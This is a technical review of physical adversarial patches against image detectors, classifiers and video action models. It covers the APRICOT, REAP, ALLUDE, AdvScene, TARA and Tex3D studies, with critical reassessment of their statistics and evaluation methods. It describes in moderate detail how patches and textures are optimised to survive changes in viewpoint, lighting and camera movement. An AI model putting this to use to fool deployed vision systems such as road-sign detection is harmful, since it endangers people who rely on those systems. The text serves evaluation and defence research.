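Because the success rate of a physical patch depends so heavily on where the camera stood, a map of the conditions in which one pattern works is more useful than a single figure. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, define such a map, the operational envelope, as a set:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the range of conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Nine numbers describe each condition. Three give the direction the camera points, three give its position relative to the object (how far round, how far up and how far away), and three describe the zoom and the position of the image centre.

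An envelope is specific to one patch, object and model. The share of conditions it covers also depends on how broad Θ is. A patch that works in 90% of views from within 2 m may work in only 10% of views from within 20 m. Researchers can't test every θ, so they test a sample and report the success rate for each range of distances or angles. They get the images in four main ways.

| Method | What the researcher can vary | What the test tends to miss |
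|---|---|---|
| Paste a transformed patch into existing images | Size, angle, position and brightness of the patch, on thousands of images | Shadows, gloss, blur and hidden parts, unless the software adds them |
| Photograph a printed patch | Anything, but slowly and at a cost | Most combinations of conditions |
| Render the patch in a simulator | Camera path, weather and time of day | Differences between the simulated world and a real one |
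| Rebuild a real scene from photographs and render new views of it | Camera position, direction and zoom | Conditions absent from the photographs, such as other lighting |

### Printed patches in ordinary places

Photographing a printed patch comes closest to a real attack, because the printer, the light and the lens all change the pattern. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches about 25 cm across and gave three to each of 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs of them in public places with their phones. The researchers designed each patch to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as a cat or a suitcase. They also used software to paste the same patches into other images. The table gives the results for patches made for and tested on the detector Faster R-CNN.

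| What the detector reported at the patch | Pasted | Photographed |
|---|---|---|
| The intended object, all patches | 50% | 17% |
| The intended object, patches under 10% of the image | 7% | 15% |
| Any object, all patches | 89% | 43% |
| Any object, patches under 10% of the image | 80% | 41% |

Patch size accounts for the whole drop in intended errors on this detector, from 50% with pasted patches to 17% with printed and photographed ones. Nearly all the photographs (333 of 344) show a patch that covers less than a tenth of the image, while a third of the pasted images do. If the pasted patches had had the same mix of sizes as the photographed ones, their rate would have been about 9%, lower than the 17% in the photographs. Size doesn't account for the drop in all errors, intended or not, because the same adjustment lowers the pasted rate only from 89% to 80%.

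The photographs contain little evidence about steep angles. The volunteers did not measure angles, so three annotators later judged them by eye, and all three agreed on about 70% of the photographs. Only 15 photographs show a patch turned by more than 45 degrees, and nine of those show patches made for Faster R-CNN. None of the nine produced the intended object, but seven produced some object, a higher rate than in head-on photographs.

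Nine photographs are too few to establish a trend, and some of these errors may have little to do with the attack. The detectors often labelled square patches as televisions, books or kites, and round ones as kites or umbrellas, which suggests that they responded partly to the card's shape and bright colours. Braunegg and colleagues photographed no harmless card of the same shape and colours, so they can't separate this effect from the attack's.

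### Pasting with the right angle and light

Testing a new patch in the same way would mean sending the volunteers out again. Pasting a digital patch into existing images is much easier, but the simplest version puts an upright square at full brightness anywhere in the image. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) measured how misleading such tests can be in *REAP*. Their benchmark adds digital patches to real photographs, though it is sometimes grouped with collections of physical patches captured on camera.

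They started with 8,433 street photographs that contain 14,651 road signs. For each sign, they used four points on its outline to compute the homography, so that a patch tilts and shrinks with the sign. They then compared the pixels of the real sign with a standard picture of the same sign to estimate the lighting, and adjusted every patch P to match:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

The factor α sets the contrast and β the brightness. On a sign in deep shade, a black and white patch appears as two similar greys. The researchers checked the method with 44 pairs of photographs, with and without a printed patch, of 11 signs in four scenes with different lighting. Applying a full perspective transform to the patch, rather than only shifting and scaling it, reduced the average error in the position of its corners by about a third.

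For the main comparison, they sorted the signs into 11 types by shape and size and computed one patch for each type from 50 photographs. For the conventional test, they made and tested the patches using a drawing of each sign on random backgrounds. The table shows how often a 10-inch (25 cm) square patch hid a sign or changed its label, counting only signs that the detector had found without a patch.

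| Detector | Drawn signs | Real signs, matched angle and light |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |

The conventional test overestimated attack success by 29 to 50 percentage points. The gap was 61 points for a version of YOLOF trained to resist patches, where the success rate was 73.4% on drawn signs and 12.7% on real ones. When each sign carried two patches of 10 by 20 inches, the gap shrank to between 13 and 18 points on the three ordinary detectors, because patches that large usually succeeded in both tests.

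The overestimate varied widely between signs, so readers cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. On YOLOF, eight of the 11 sign types had success rates of 99.9% or 100% in the conventional test, but their rates on real signs ranged from 12% to 89%. The conventional test therefore could not show which signs were easiest to attack.

Much of the overestimate comes from ignoring lighting. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. An unadjusted patch on a dim sign has more contrast than a printed one could have there. Simplifying the geometry mattered much less. YOLOF's average precision under attack fell from 47.4 to 30.6 without the lighting adjustment, but only to 46.0 when the researchers shifted and scaled the patch instead of using the full perspective. Perspective may have made so little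 difference because road signs mostly face the traffic, so a test on objects seen from all sides could give a different result.

The conventional test also replaced the sign and made its patches from drawings, so these experiments don't show that the whole gap comes from the way software draws the patch. Preparing the patch for variation in colour helped little. Faster R-CNN missed or misread 15.5% to 16.1% of signs when the search for the patch included random colour changes, compared with 15.4% when it didn't.

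The benchmark covers thousands of real lighting conditions, but α and β apply to a whole sign, so it can't reproduce a shadow that falls across half a patch. Each photograph shows a sign from one position, so researchers can compare success on large and small signs, but they can't move the camera around one sign to see where a patch stops working.

### Simulated streets

In a simulator, a researcher can put the camera anywhere and repeat the same drive in fog or at night. Many such tests use the driving simulator CARLA. But as Yuan and Zhang point out, a simulated street may not match any real place where someone might deploy a patch.

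Some simulator tests also paste the patch into the image. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure in which the simulator draws a plain green area on an object, and separate software then finds the area's corners and covers it with the patch. If the corners are off by a couple of pixels, the patch changes from frame to frame in ways a printed one never would. The pasted patch also doesn't respond to the simulated light. The paper's tool avoids both problems by putting the pattern on the 3D object before the simulator draws the scene.

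In one test, the researchers applied several fixed textures to the same virtual Audi and varied either the weather or the camera path. They had made one texture, ALLUDE, for the detector DETR, using a still, raised camera at noon. Another, RAUCA, is an earlier camouflage made for a different detector. They measured DETR's average precision for the car on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that DETR never found it.

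| Texture | Raised camera, noon | Raised camera, night | Raised camera, heavy rain | Flyover, noon | Close orbit, noon | Wide orbit, noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Phute and colleagues conclude that their texture works in all nine weather and lighting conditions they tested. At night and in heavy rain, however, random noise hid the car almost as well as the optimised textures did, so those conditions show little about the optimised pattern. The clearest evidence comes from noon and two of the three fog settings, where noise had no effect and both RAUCA and their texture reduced the score to zero.

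Camera movement weakened the new texture much more than it weakened RAUCA, although the two would have looked equally good in a test with a still camera. The new texture did worse than noise in the flyover and the close orbit, and no better in the wide orbit. RAUCA also lost much of its effect, but it still did better than noise on all three paths.

The researchers also made new textures for 100 combinations of object, camera path, weather, detector and search method. They left out 14 combinations in which the detector missed the object even without an attack, and 40 of the other 86 attacks succeeded. The success rate was 78% with a still, raised camera and 20% with the flyover. Weather had no statistically significant effect, but they tested each texture in the same weather they had made it in, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed texture still works when the weather changes.

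Phute and colleagues do not compare their simulated results with filmed ones. Their comparisons between textures are informative, but the scores could be quite different on a real car.

### Rebuilding a real scene

Yuan and Zhang try to combine the control of a simulator with the appearance of a real place. They photograph a scene from many sides without any patch and rebuild it with 3D Gaussian splatting. They then use existing attack methods to compute a patch for one chosen view, called the anchor view. After embedding the patch in the rebuilt scene, they render the scene from new camera positions, and the model under attack labels each picture.

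Embedding the patch is hard because the anchor view doesn't determine depth. Many arrangements of blobs match that view equally well, but most of them are wrong. For example, a coloured sheet floating 10 cm in front of a road sign can look exactly like a patch on the sign from one position, then appear to slide off it as soon as the camera moves.

The researchers recolour the blobs that already form the object's surface and add many new ones to reproduce the fine detail of the patch. In the anchor view, they minimise two errors:

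$$\mathcal{L}_{patch} = \frac{\sum_p M(p)\,\|I(p)-I^{\star}(p)\|_1}{\sum_p M(p)} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{keep} = \frac{\sum_p (1-M(p))\,\|I(p)-I^{0}(p)\|_1}{\sum_p (1-M(p))}$$

M(p) is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. I is the current rendering, $I^{\star}$ is the picture with the intended patch and $I^{0}$ is the rendering of the clean scene. Minimising the first error gives the patch its intended appearance, and minimising the second keeps the rest of the scene unchanged. In other views, the researchers have no picture of the patch to copy, so they only require that nothing changes outside the area it should cover. They also estimate the plane of the object's front surface and keep the new blobs close to it.

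Without this last constraint, the patch matched the anchor view slightly better, with the error falling from 0.127 to 0.115, but the depth error from other views rose from 0.124 to 0.135. A close match in one view is therefore weak evidence that the patch is positioned correctly.

### The check against printed patches

Yuan and Zhang used seven real scenes, with about 305 images each, to test whether their renderings could replace filming. The objects were three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They attached printed patches to the objects and photographed them from many positions. They then estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the rebuilt scene from the same place. For comparison, they also transformed the flat patch to match each position and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene. A Vision Transformer then classified the images,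 and an attack counted as a success only if it produced a wrong label the researchers had chosen beforehand.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
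| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Pasting fails most strikingly in views from less than 1 m away and more than 45 degrees to the side, where the pasted patch worked in 60% of cases and the printed patch in only 0.19%. Measuring a rate that low takes more than 500 images, so this result doesn't depend on a few unlucky photographs.

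Yuan and Zhang attribute the failure to the pasted patch keeping too much of its front-facing appearance. A correct homography would make a flat patch narrower when viewed from the side, as it does in the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues. The result is therefore strong evidence against the pasting method used in this test, but weaker evidence against pasting that follows the true outline of the surface.

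Pasting overestimated success in two of the eight ranges and underestimated it in the other six, so the errors largely cancelled over all images, leaving a gap of 6.5 points. Yuan and Zhang measure agreement as 100% minus the gap between the two success rates, which gives 93.5% for pasting and 99.3% for AdvScene. Guessing 45% for everything, without looking at the images, would score 99.7% on the same measure.

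The errors within each range are much more informative. If each range counts equally, pasting is off by an average of 19 percentage points and AdvScene by 6. The constant guess of 45% is off by 20, so this version of pasting was hardly better than no test at predicting where the patch would work.

Errors can also cancel within a range. Two methods may both give a success rate of 50% while disagreeing about every image. The overall rates of 45.26% and 45.96% are compatible with agreement on anywhere from 9% to 99% of the images. Because each photograph has a matching rendering, the researchers could have compared the labels pair by pair, but they report only the rates.

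AdvScene was least accurate beyond 3 m, where it overestimated success by 17 points in the nearly head-on views and 15 in the more angled ones. Pasting underestimated success by 11 and 12 points, so it was slightly more accurate at that range. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or in the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. They therefore base their later conclusions on near and medium distances.

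The table also shows that, between 1 and 3 m, the printed patch succeeded more often beyond 45 degrees (66.89% of cases) than from nearly head-on, although foreshortening should have made it less effective. This may be because each range mixes different objects. If most of the steep views at this distance came from one or two objects that were easy to attack, the rate would be high for reasons unrelated to the angle. Yuan and Zhang don't give the results for each object or the number of images in each range, so this explanation can't be checked. But differences between the objects can't explain why pasting failed at close range, because the pasted and printed patches appeared on the same objects from the same positions.

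### The shape of the envelope

For the larger tests, Yuan and Zhang used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from all sides, and 28 road-sign scenes from Waymo, a collection of recordings from cameras on cars. They made one patch per scene, normally covering 20% of the object, and rendered 2,457 views of each scene. They varied the nine numbers that describe a view one at a time, giving each number 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each value.

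On the everyday objects, attacks aiming for a particular wrong label worked best near the anchor view. Their success fell sharply as the camera moved around the object, moved closer or farther away, or turned so that the object shifted towards the edge of the picture. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis had much less effect. Rolling doesn't change the patch's size or shape in the picture, and the search had already included rotations of up to 20 degrees.

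Attacks that only had to cause some error, or to hide the object from a detector, worked in a wider range of views. Even without a patch, models make more of these errors when the view is difficult, so Yuan and Zhang use attack gain for these attacks. The gain also fell as the view moved away from the original.

The envelopes were lopsided on roads. A sign stands to one side of the car, so the anchor view usually shows it at an angle. Moving the camera one way gives a more head-on view of the sign, while moving it the other way makes the sign look narrower or pushes it towards the edge of the picture. A single figure such as "works within 30 degrees" would be misleading, because the patch might still work after a large change in one direction but only a very small change in the other.

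The range of views in which the patch worked also depended on the model. Under identical changes of view, the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR lost and regained the object at different distances and angles. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on texture close to the object and RT-DETR more on the whole image, but they don't test this explanation. An attack that fools two detectors equally often in the anchor view may therefore fool them at considerably different rates once the camera moves.

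Changing one number at a time measures the envelope only along nine lines through the anchor view, leaving most of the space between them unexplored. A patch may still work after a move to the side or a move backwards alone, but fail when both happen together, as they do when a car approaches a sign. A full grid with 91 values for each of the nine numbers would need more than 10¹⁷ pictures.

Yuan and Zhang also moved patches between scenes, for example from a book in one scene to books in others. The rate at which the patches produced the chosen label fell almost to the rate without a patch. Each patch came from a search over one scene, whereas the universal perturbations that work on thousands of clips came from searches over many. The result shows that a patch made for a single scene rarely works elsewhere by luck, but it doesn't rule out that a patch made for many scenes could work in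 new ones.

### What widened the envelope

The same setup can show which features of a patch help it keep working when the view changes. Without Expectation over Transformation, which averages over many altered versions of the image during the search, the patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Mild alterations helped slightly and stronger ones helped a great deal, but the strongest brought no consistent further improvement.

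Most of the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Patches made only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, failed in nearly all new views. Adding these effects to the geometric changes helped the patch work over a wider range of distances, perhaps because distant objects also lose detail.

Larger patches succeeded more often, as they did on road signs in REAP, but they still failed at unfavourable distances and steep angles. Round and square patches worked across similar ranges of conditions. Restricting the patch to printable colours made little difference to where it worked, and smoothing its pattern helped only a little. Yuan and Zhang ran these comparisons on everyday objects, using attacks designed to produce a chosen label, so the relative effects of these factors may differ for attacks that hide an object.

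### Gaps in the map

All these patches came from a single anchor view, which the search altered only as a flat image. Attacks that optimise a texture on a 3D model from many directions could have much wider envelopes. The narrow envelopes here therefore apply to a common way of making patches and are not an upper limit on what a physical attack can do.

The check with printed patches covered one classifier and one kind of attack, in which the patch must produce a chosen label. Yuan and Zhang did not do a similar check for hiding objects from detectors, the only attack they tested on roads. Their driving results also give distance as a multiple of the anchor distance instead of in metres. In the check, AdvScene overestimated success beyond 3 m, and a camera on a car is often farther than that from a roadside sign. The measured gain at each distance is much less certain than the lopsided shape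 of the road envelopes, which has a clear geometric cause.

The scenes are mostly static and keep the lighting of the original photographs. Yuan and Zhang did not test changes in lighting, shadows, weather or motion blur, and they list these gaps among the limitations. Lighting is a serious omission because it mattered more than perspective in tests by Hingun and colleagues.

The models in these tests also process each image separately, so the envelope covers only single views. It can indicate which frames would fool an image classifier as a camera approaches a sign, but not how a video model would respond to the whole sequence.

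## When scene and camera movement change together

A video model receives a sequence of frames, and a patch that is small and tilted in one frame is usually small and tilted in the next. A patch that works in 65% of views tested separately may therefore fail for most of one clip and succeed throughout another.

How much this matters depends on how the model combines frames. In a hypothetical model that averages a score over the clip, the correct label might lead by 2 points in an ordinary frame and trail by 1 point in a frame where the patch works. The clip's label would then change only if the patch worked in more than two-thirds of the frames, so the attack would fail at 60% and succeed at 70%. Real models weigh frames in more complicated ways, so nobody can calculate an attack's success on clips from its success on single images.

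The patch also tends to be covered when the attacker needs it to be visible. In a kitchen, the hand covering it is often the one performing the action, so the patch may be hidden just as the clearest evidence for the correct label appears.

A video's content changes along with the camera movement. Someone washing a plate looks down and stands fairly still, while someone fetching a pan turns and walks. A single pattern for both clips has to work across different actions and backgrounds as well as different movement. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from experiments by Xia and colleagues, who designed the Trajectory-aware adversarial Alignment and Refinement Attack (TARA) to address it in October 2026.

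### The observation trajectory

For a flat patch, two things determine its appearance in frame t of clip i. The homography $H_{it}$ gives its position, size and tilt. The visibility mask $M_{it}$ holds a number for each pixel, 1 where the camera sees the patch and 0 where it doesn't, with values in between for partial coverage. The observation trajectory is the whole sequence of these pairs:

$$\gamma_i = \{(H_{it}, M_{it})\}_{t=1}^{T_i}$$

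With a trajectory, software can add any texture δ to the clip:

$$\tilde{x}_{it} = (1 - M_{it}) \odot x_{it} + M_{it} \odot W_{H_{it}}(\delta)$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the original frame, $W_{H_{it}}$ warps the texture into the right shape and place, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The texture replaces the original pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. The calculation is differentiable, so gradients from every frame can be used to optimise the single texture.

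Because the equation has no term for light, TARA's digital results may be too high in dim scenes, as Hingun and colleagues found for unadjusted patches on road signs.

Xia and colleagues prepared trajectories for 605 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS-100 and 328 from Something-Something V2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects. An annotator marked a roughly flat area in one frame. Software tracked points in that area through the clip, computed a homography from their positions, and excluded hands and other objects in front of the area from the mask. People then checked the result for drift, sudden changes of size and occlusion errors.

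In the kitchen clips, only 74% of the sampled frames have a valid position for the patch. In the rest, the patch is out of view or the software lost track of it, so the model receives the frame unchanged. This puts the attack at a disadvantage, because a real patch would be visible in some of those frames. However, the choice of clips favours the attack, because every clip needed a flat surface that the software could track.

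### Why two clips can conflict

A shared texture has to follow the gradients of many clips at once. If the attacker takes a small step of size α along the gradient of clip A, the loss on clip B changes by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx \alpha \, g_A \cdot g_B$$

The attacker wants both losses to rise, whereas training lowers them, so *Recon* (2023), which studies networks that learn several tasks, gives the same relation with the opposite sign. As with near and far views, the two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, a definition that goes back to *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020).

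Suppose a texture has just two squares, each with one brightness value. In clip A, the camera is close and the gradient is (4, 1), so brightening either square helps the attack. In clip B, the patch is farther away and the gradient is (−1, 1), so the first square should become darker. The dot product is −3. With a step size of 0.1, the possible updates have these effects:

| How the attacker combines the gradients | Direction of the update | Change in loss on clip A | Change in loss on clip B |
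|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A only | (4, 1) | +1.70 | −0.30 |
| Clip B only | (−1, 1) | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Plain average | (1.5, 1) | +0.70 | −0.05 |
| Average with B counted twice | (0.67, 1) | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| Overlap with B removed from A, then averaged | (0.75, 1.75) | +0.48 | +0.10 |

The plain average harms clip B, although the average loss rises.

The last row follows the method of Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, assuming that clip B is the harder of the two. They independently identified the same problem in camouflage for cars, where gradients from different viewpoints can cancel one another. Their method sorts the views by difficulty, keeps the hardest view's gradient and subtracts from each later gradient any overlap with the earlier ones. This removes repetition as well as conflict, so a dozen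 similar views can't dominate the update.

Researchers disagree about how much such gradient conflicts matter. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* reports that removing them substantially improved learning. But *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting gradient pairs throughout training and found that the count did not correlate well with performance. Both studies train a network's weights, so neither establishes how much conflicts matter when optimising a texture.

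Xia and colleagues found substantial disagreement between clips when they optimised a texture directly, and less after the first stage of TARA. Given the work on multi-task learning, this doesn't establish that TARA is effective because it reduces this disagreement. The success rates with and without the first stage are better evidence of that stage's value.

### TARA's two stages

The first stage works on representations, the lists of numbers inside a model that summarise a clip shortly before the model produces its answer. Let $z_i^a$ be the representation of clip i with the texture and $z_i^c$ the one without it. For a batch of K clips, the search minimises

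$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{softplus}\left(\frac{s(z_i^a, z_i^c) - s(z_i^a, z_j^a)}{\tau}\right)$$

The function s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and τ is 0.1. The function softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of max(0, u). The loss is small when an attacked clip resembles other attacked clips more than its own original. If the similarity to the original is 0.9 and the similarity to another attacked clip is 0.3, that pair adds about 6 to the loss. If the two values are swapped, it adds about 0.002.

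This stage moves the model's internal representations of the attacked clips towards a common region, so one change to the texture is more likely to push several of them in a useful direction. However, the loss does not use the correct labels, and the model could still tell the clips apart even when their representations are closer together.

The second stage therefore lowers the probability p of the correct label $y_i$ directly:

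$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_i w_i \log p\left(y_i \mid \tilde{X}_i\right), \qquad w_i \propto \text{clip}\left(\sqrt{\frac{a_{ref}}{a_i}},\ 0.5,\ 2\right)$$

$\tilde{X}_i$ is the attacked clip, $a_i$ is the texture's total visible area across the clip's frames, and $a_{ref}$ is the median of these areas in the batch. A clip that shows a quarter of the median area gets double weight, and one that shows four times the median gets half weight. If clip A in the example shows four times as much of the texture as clip B, B counts twice as much as A, and the harm to B becomes a small gain.

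That comparison holds when steps are proportional to the gradient. TARA's second stage uses only the sign of the combined gradient for each colour value and changes the value by a fixed amount, so the weights affect the update only where they reverse a sign. TARA's objective is also still an average, and unlike R-PGA's worst-case search, TARA has no mechanism for returning to the trajectories on which the texture keeps failing.

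### Results on held-out clips

Xia and colleagues made a separate round texture, 24 pixels in radius, for each model. They tested action anticipation on kitchen clips and action recognition on clips from Something-Something V2. They counted an attack as successful if it made a correct prediction wrong. They trained every baseline on the same annotated trajectories, so their version of EOT is a stronger baseline than one that only samples random rotations and sizes.

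| Task and model | Black patch | EOT | Best rival | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation, V-JEPA2-L | 3.3% | 25.1% | 25.1% (EOT) | 26.1% |
| Anticipation, V-JEPA2.1-B | 5.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% (EOT) | 67.1% |
| Anticipation, AVT-B | 5.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% (PhyCamo) | 30.0% |
| **Anticipation, average** | **4.4%** | **35.7%** | **35.7% (EOT)** | **41.1%** |
| Recognition, V-JEPA2-L | 5.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% (EOT) | 34.7% |
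| Recognition, VideoMAE-B | 10.8% | 16.9% | 17.7% (Kim and colleagues) | 17.7% |
| Recognition, InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 13.2% | 23.5% (PhyCamo) | 25.7% |
| **Recognition, average** | **6.4%** | **20.2%** | **20.2% (EOT)** | **26.0%** |

Covering part of the scene with a black patch causes few errors, so about 37 points of the average success in anticipation and 20 points in recognition depend on the texture's pattern. The texture has the smallest advantage over the black patch on VideoMAE-B, a model from 2022, at only 7 points.

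TARA's advantage over other optimised textures is less certain. It has the highest average in both tasks, but it ties with the best rival on AVT-B and VideoMAE-B. The percentages for V-JEPA2-L in anticipation are consistent with a total of 211 eligible clips. If that is the total, TARA leads EOT by two clips.

Almost all these results come from a single run of the search. For V-JEPA2-L, Xia and colleagues repeated TARA with two more random seeds, which gave held-out rates of 26.1% and 24.6% on anticipation. The three runs average 25.6%, half a percentage point above EOT's single run, but the worst of them is below EOT's. The recognition rates varied less, from 34.0% to 34.7%. Repeating the search shows how much chance affects the texture, but not how much the rate would change on a different set of clips.

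TARA's lead was much larger against DiLA, a model that generates future frames. On 82 held-out clips, TARA raised the mean squared error between generated and real frames from 0.024 to 0.067, while a black patch raised it to 0.027 and the best rival attack to 0.033. For this task, TARA's second stage maximised changes outside the patch, and in the paper's examples the errors spread well beyond it.

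### What training along trajectories adds

The researchers also removed parts of the method and averaged the anticipation results over the three models.

| Version of TARA | Clips used in the search | Held-out clips |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, texture fixed at the image centre | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| First stage only, along trajectories | 43.2% | 39.2% |
| Second stage only, along trajectories | 47.2% | 36.4% |
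| Both stages, along trajectories | 48.6% | 41.1% |

Optimising the texture only in a fixed position, upright, fully visible and in the middle of the picture, removed nearly all its effect when it moved with an object. It reached 6.6%, barely better than the black patch at 4.4%.

EOT with the annotated trajectories reached 35.7%, so most of the improvement over a fixed position comes from the trajectories, which any method can use. TARA's own additions account for the remaining 5.4 points.

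The first stage seems to help especially with new clips. When each stage was used alone, the success rate fell by 4.0 points from the search clips to the held-out clips for the first stage and by 10.8 points for the second, probably because the second stage can exploit details tied to the labels of particular clips. But most of this difference comes from V-JEPA2.1-B. On V-JEPA2-L, each stage alone had a 22.7% success rate on held-out clips.

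### Separating content from movement

Xia and colleagues ran their crossed test on V-JEPA2-L with 74 kitchen clips from the search and 74 clips from 35 new recordings of their own. They rendered the finished texture into each group of clips, using either trajectories from the search or new ones from the recordings.

| Texture | Familiar content, familiar movement | New content, familiar movement | Familiar content, new movement | New content, new movement |
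|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA | 40.5% | 43.2% | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| EOT | 32.4% | 32.4% | 24.3% | 16.2% |
| Fixed at the image centre | 17.6% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 9.5% |

New movement lowered TARA's success rate by 9.0 points when the content was familiar and by 14.4 points when it was new. New content raised the rate by 2.7 points with familiar movement and lowered it by 2.7 with new movement, so it had no effect on average. For EOT, new movement lowered the success rate by an average of about 12 points, and new content by about 4. Changing both halved EOT's success rate.

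The finding that movement matters more fits both the failure of the texture trained at a fixed position and the digital experiments, where universal perturbations worked on thousands of unfamiliar clips as long as the pixels stayed the same. Four other methods did little or no worse with new movement, but none exceeded 22% under any condition, so their results had less room to fall.

The sample is too small for precise estimates. If the 74 clips were independent, the 95% margin of error on TARA's 28.8% would be about 10 points either way. But clips from the same recording share a room, a person and a camera, so the true margin is wider. If all clips from the same recording gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 35, the number of recordings, and the margin would be about 15 points. The drop from 43.2% to 28.8% could therefore be much smaller or larger in another sample. Comparing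 the two rates clip by clip would be more precise, since both come from the same clips, but Xia and colleagues report only the totals.

Two of TARA's four rates also can't come from a single pass over 74 clips. One is 28.8%, but 21 successes would give 28.4% and 22 would give 29.7%. Both rates would fit an average of three passes, though Xia and colleagues do not describe averaging.

The mixed conditions are also artificial. When a texture follows a trajectory from another video, it doesn't stay on any surface in the scene. It may slide across a worktop, or disappear as if covered by a hand when no hand is there. The experiment can separate the two factors only by detaching the texture from the scene's surfaces, so its results for mixed conditions may not apply to a patch on a real object.

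The change in movement tested here is also a specific one, from the head-mounted cameras of EPIC-KITCHENS to the researchers' own recordings. The attack might lose less of its effectiveness on another kitchen clip from EPIC-KITCHENS, and more on footage from a camera mounted on a vehicle.

### Textures in new recordings

Xia and colleagues also tested the textures in their own recordings, each with its own movement. They first added the textures digitally. On the anticipation task, V-JEPA2-L made errors on 32.4% of eligible clips with TARA and 29.7% with EOT, which is consistent with 24 and 22 of 74 clips.

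This test also uses new content and new movement, but EOT scored almost twice its 16.2% in the crossed test. TARA's lead shrank from 12.6 points to 2.7. The researchers don't explain the difference, and it leaves TARA's advantage under new conditions quite uncertain. On V-JEPA2.1-B, the two methods tied at 58.8%. TARA had a clearer lead in recognition on InternVideo2, with 50.0% against 40.3% for EOT and 43.5% for the best rival.

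For the physical test, the researchers printed the EOT and TARA textures at a fixed size, attached them to roughly flat surfaces and filmed people performing actions. They made matching recordings with a white patch in the same place.

| Printed texture, tested on V-JEPA2-L | Anticipation | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| TARA | 32.1% | 28.2% |

These rates are close to the digital ones, which suggests that printing and filming did not destroy the effect. Xia and colleagues do not state how many printed clips were eligible. The percentages are consistent with as few as 28 clips for anticipation and 39 for recognition. With those totals, TARA would lead by one clip in anticipation and two in recognition.

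The white patch is a good control for the effect of covering part of the scene, but not for differences between performances of the same action. These differences may change a model's answer between takes even when the patch is white in both. A second recording of each action with the white patch would have shown how often this happens. Without it, it is unclear whether some of the errors came from the new take rather than the texture.

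The researchers recorded in whatever lighting they had, and simulated changes in lighting and exposure rather than physically varying either one while keeping everything else the same. The texture's success remained fairly stable when they changed its brightness or added noise or compression, but strong blur reduced it, particularly in anticipation. A uniform change in brightness does not reproduce shadows, reflections or the camera's own adjustments, so the effect of real lighting on a moving texture remains unknown.

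All the surfaces were roughly flat, so the results don't cover clothes or other curved objects. Xia and colleagues also had full access to each model's weights and made a new texture for each one, so their results cover new recordings but not transfer to unknown models. No other group is known to have replicated the work or published a reply.

### Other patterns that move with an object

Physical patterns for moving scenes predate TARA. *A motional but temporally consistent physical video examples* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses object tracking to produce a mask that moves through the video, and records the path of the mask's centre. It shares gradients between frames to produce one consistent patch instead of a different pattern for every frame. The paper reports a success rate of 77.5% against a real-time action-recognition system. This can't be compared directly with TARA's printed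 results because the target models and recordings differ.

Du and colleagues describe their attack as the first physical-world attack on human action recognition, although Pony and colleagues had already used a flickering bulb. A year later, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) listed the bulb as the only such attack and left out Du and colleagues' moving patch. The evidence from before 2025 appears thin, and none of it separates the effect of scene content from that of camera movement.

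*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's next movements. It compares a flat patch with a texture that covers an object's whole surface. In simulation, the task failure rate was 100% in the patch's original setting, but fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object turned. With the texture, the rate stayed between about 81% and 88%. Even without an attack, OpenVLA, one of the models in the study, failed at 24.1% of the tasks.

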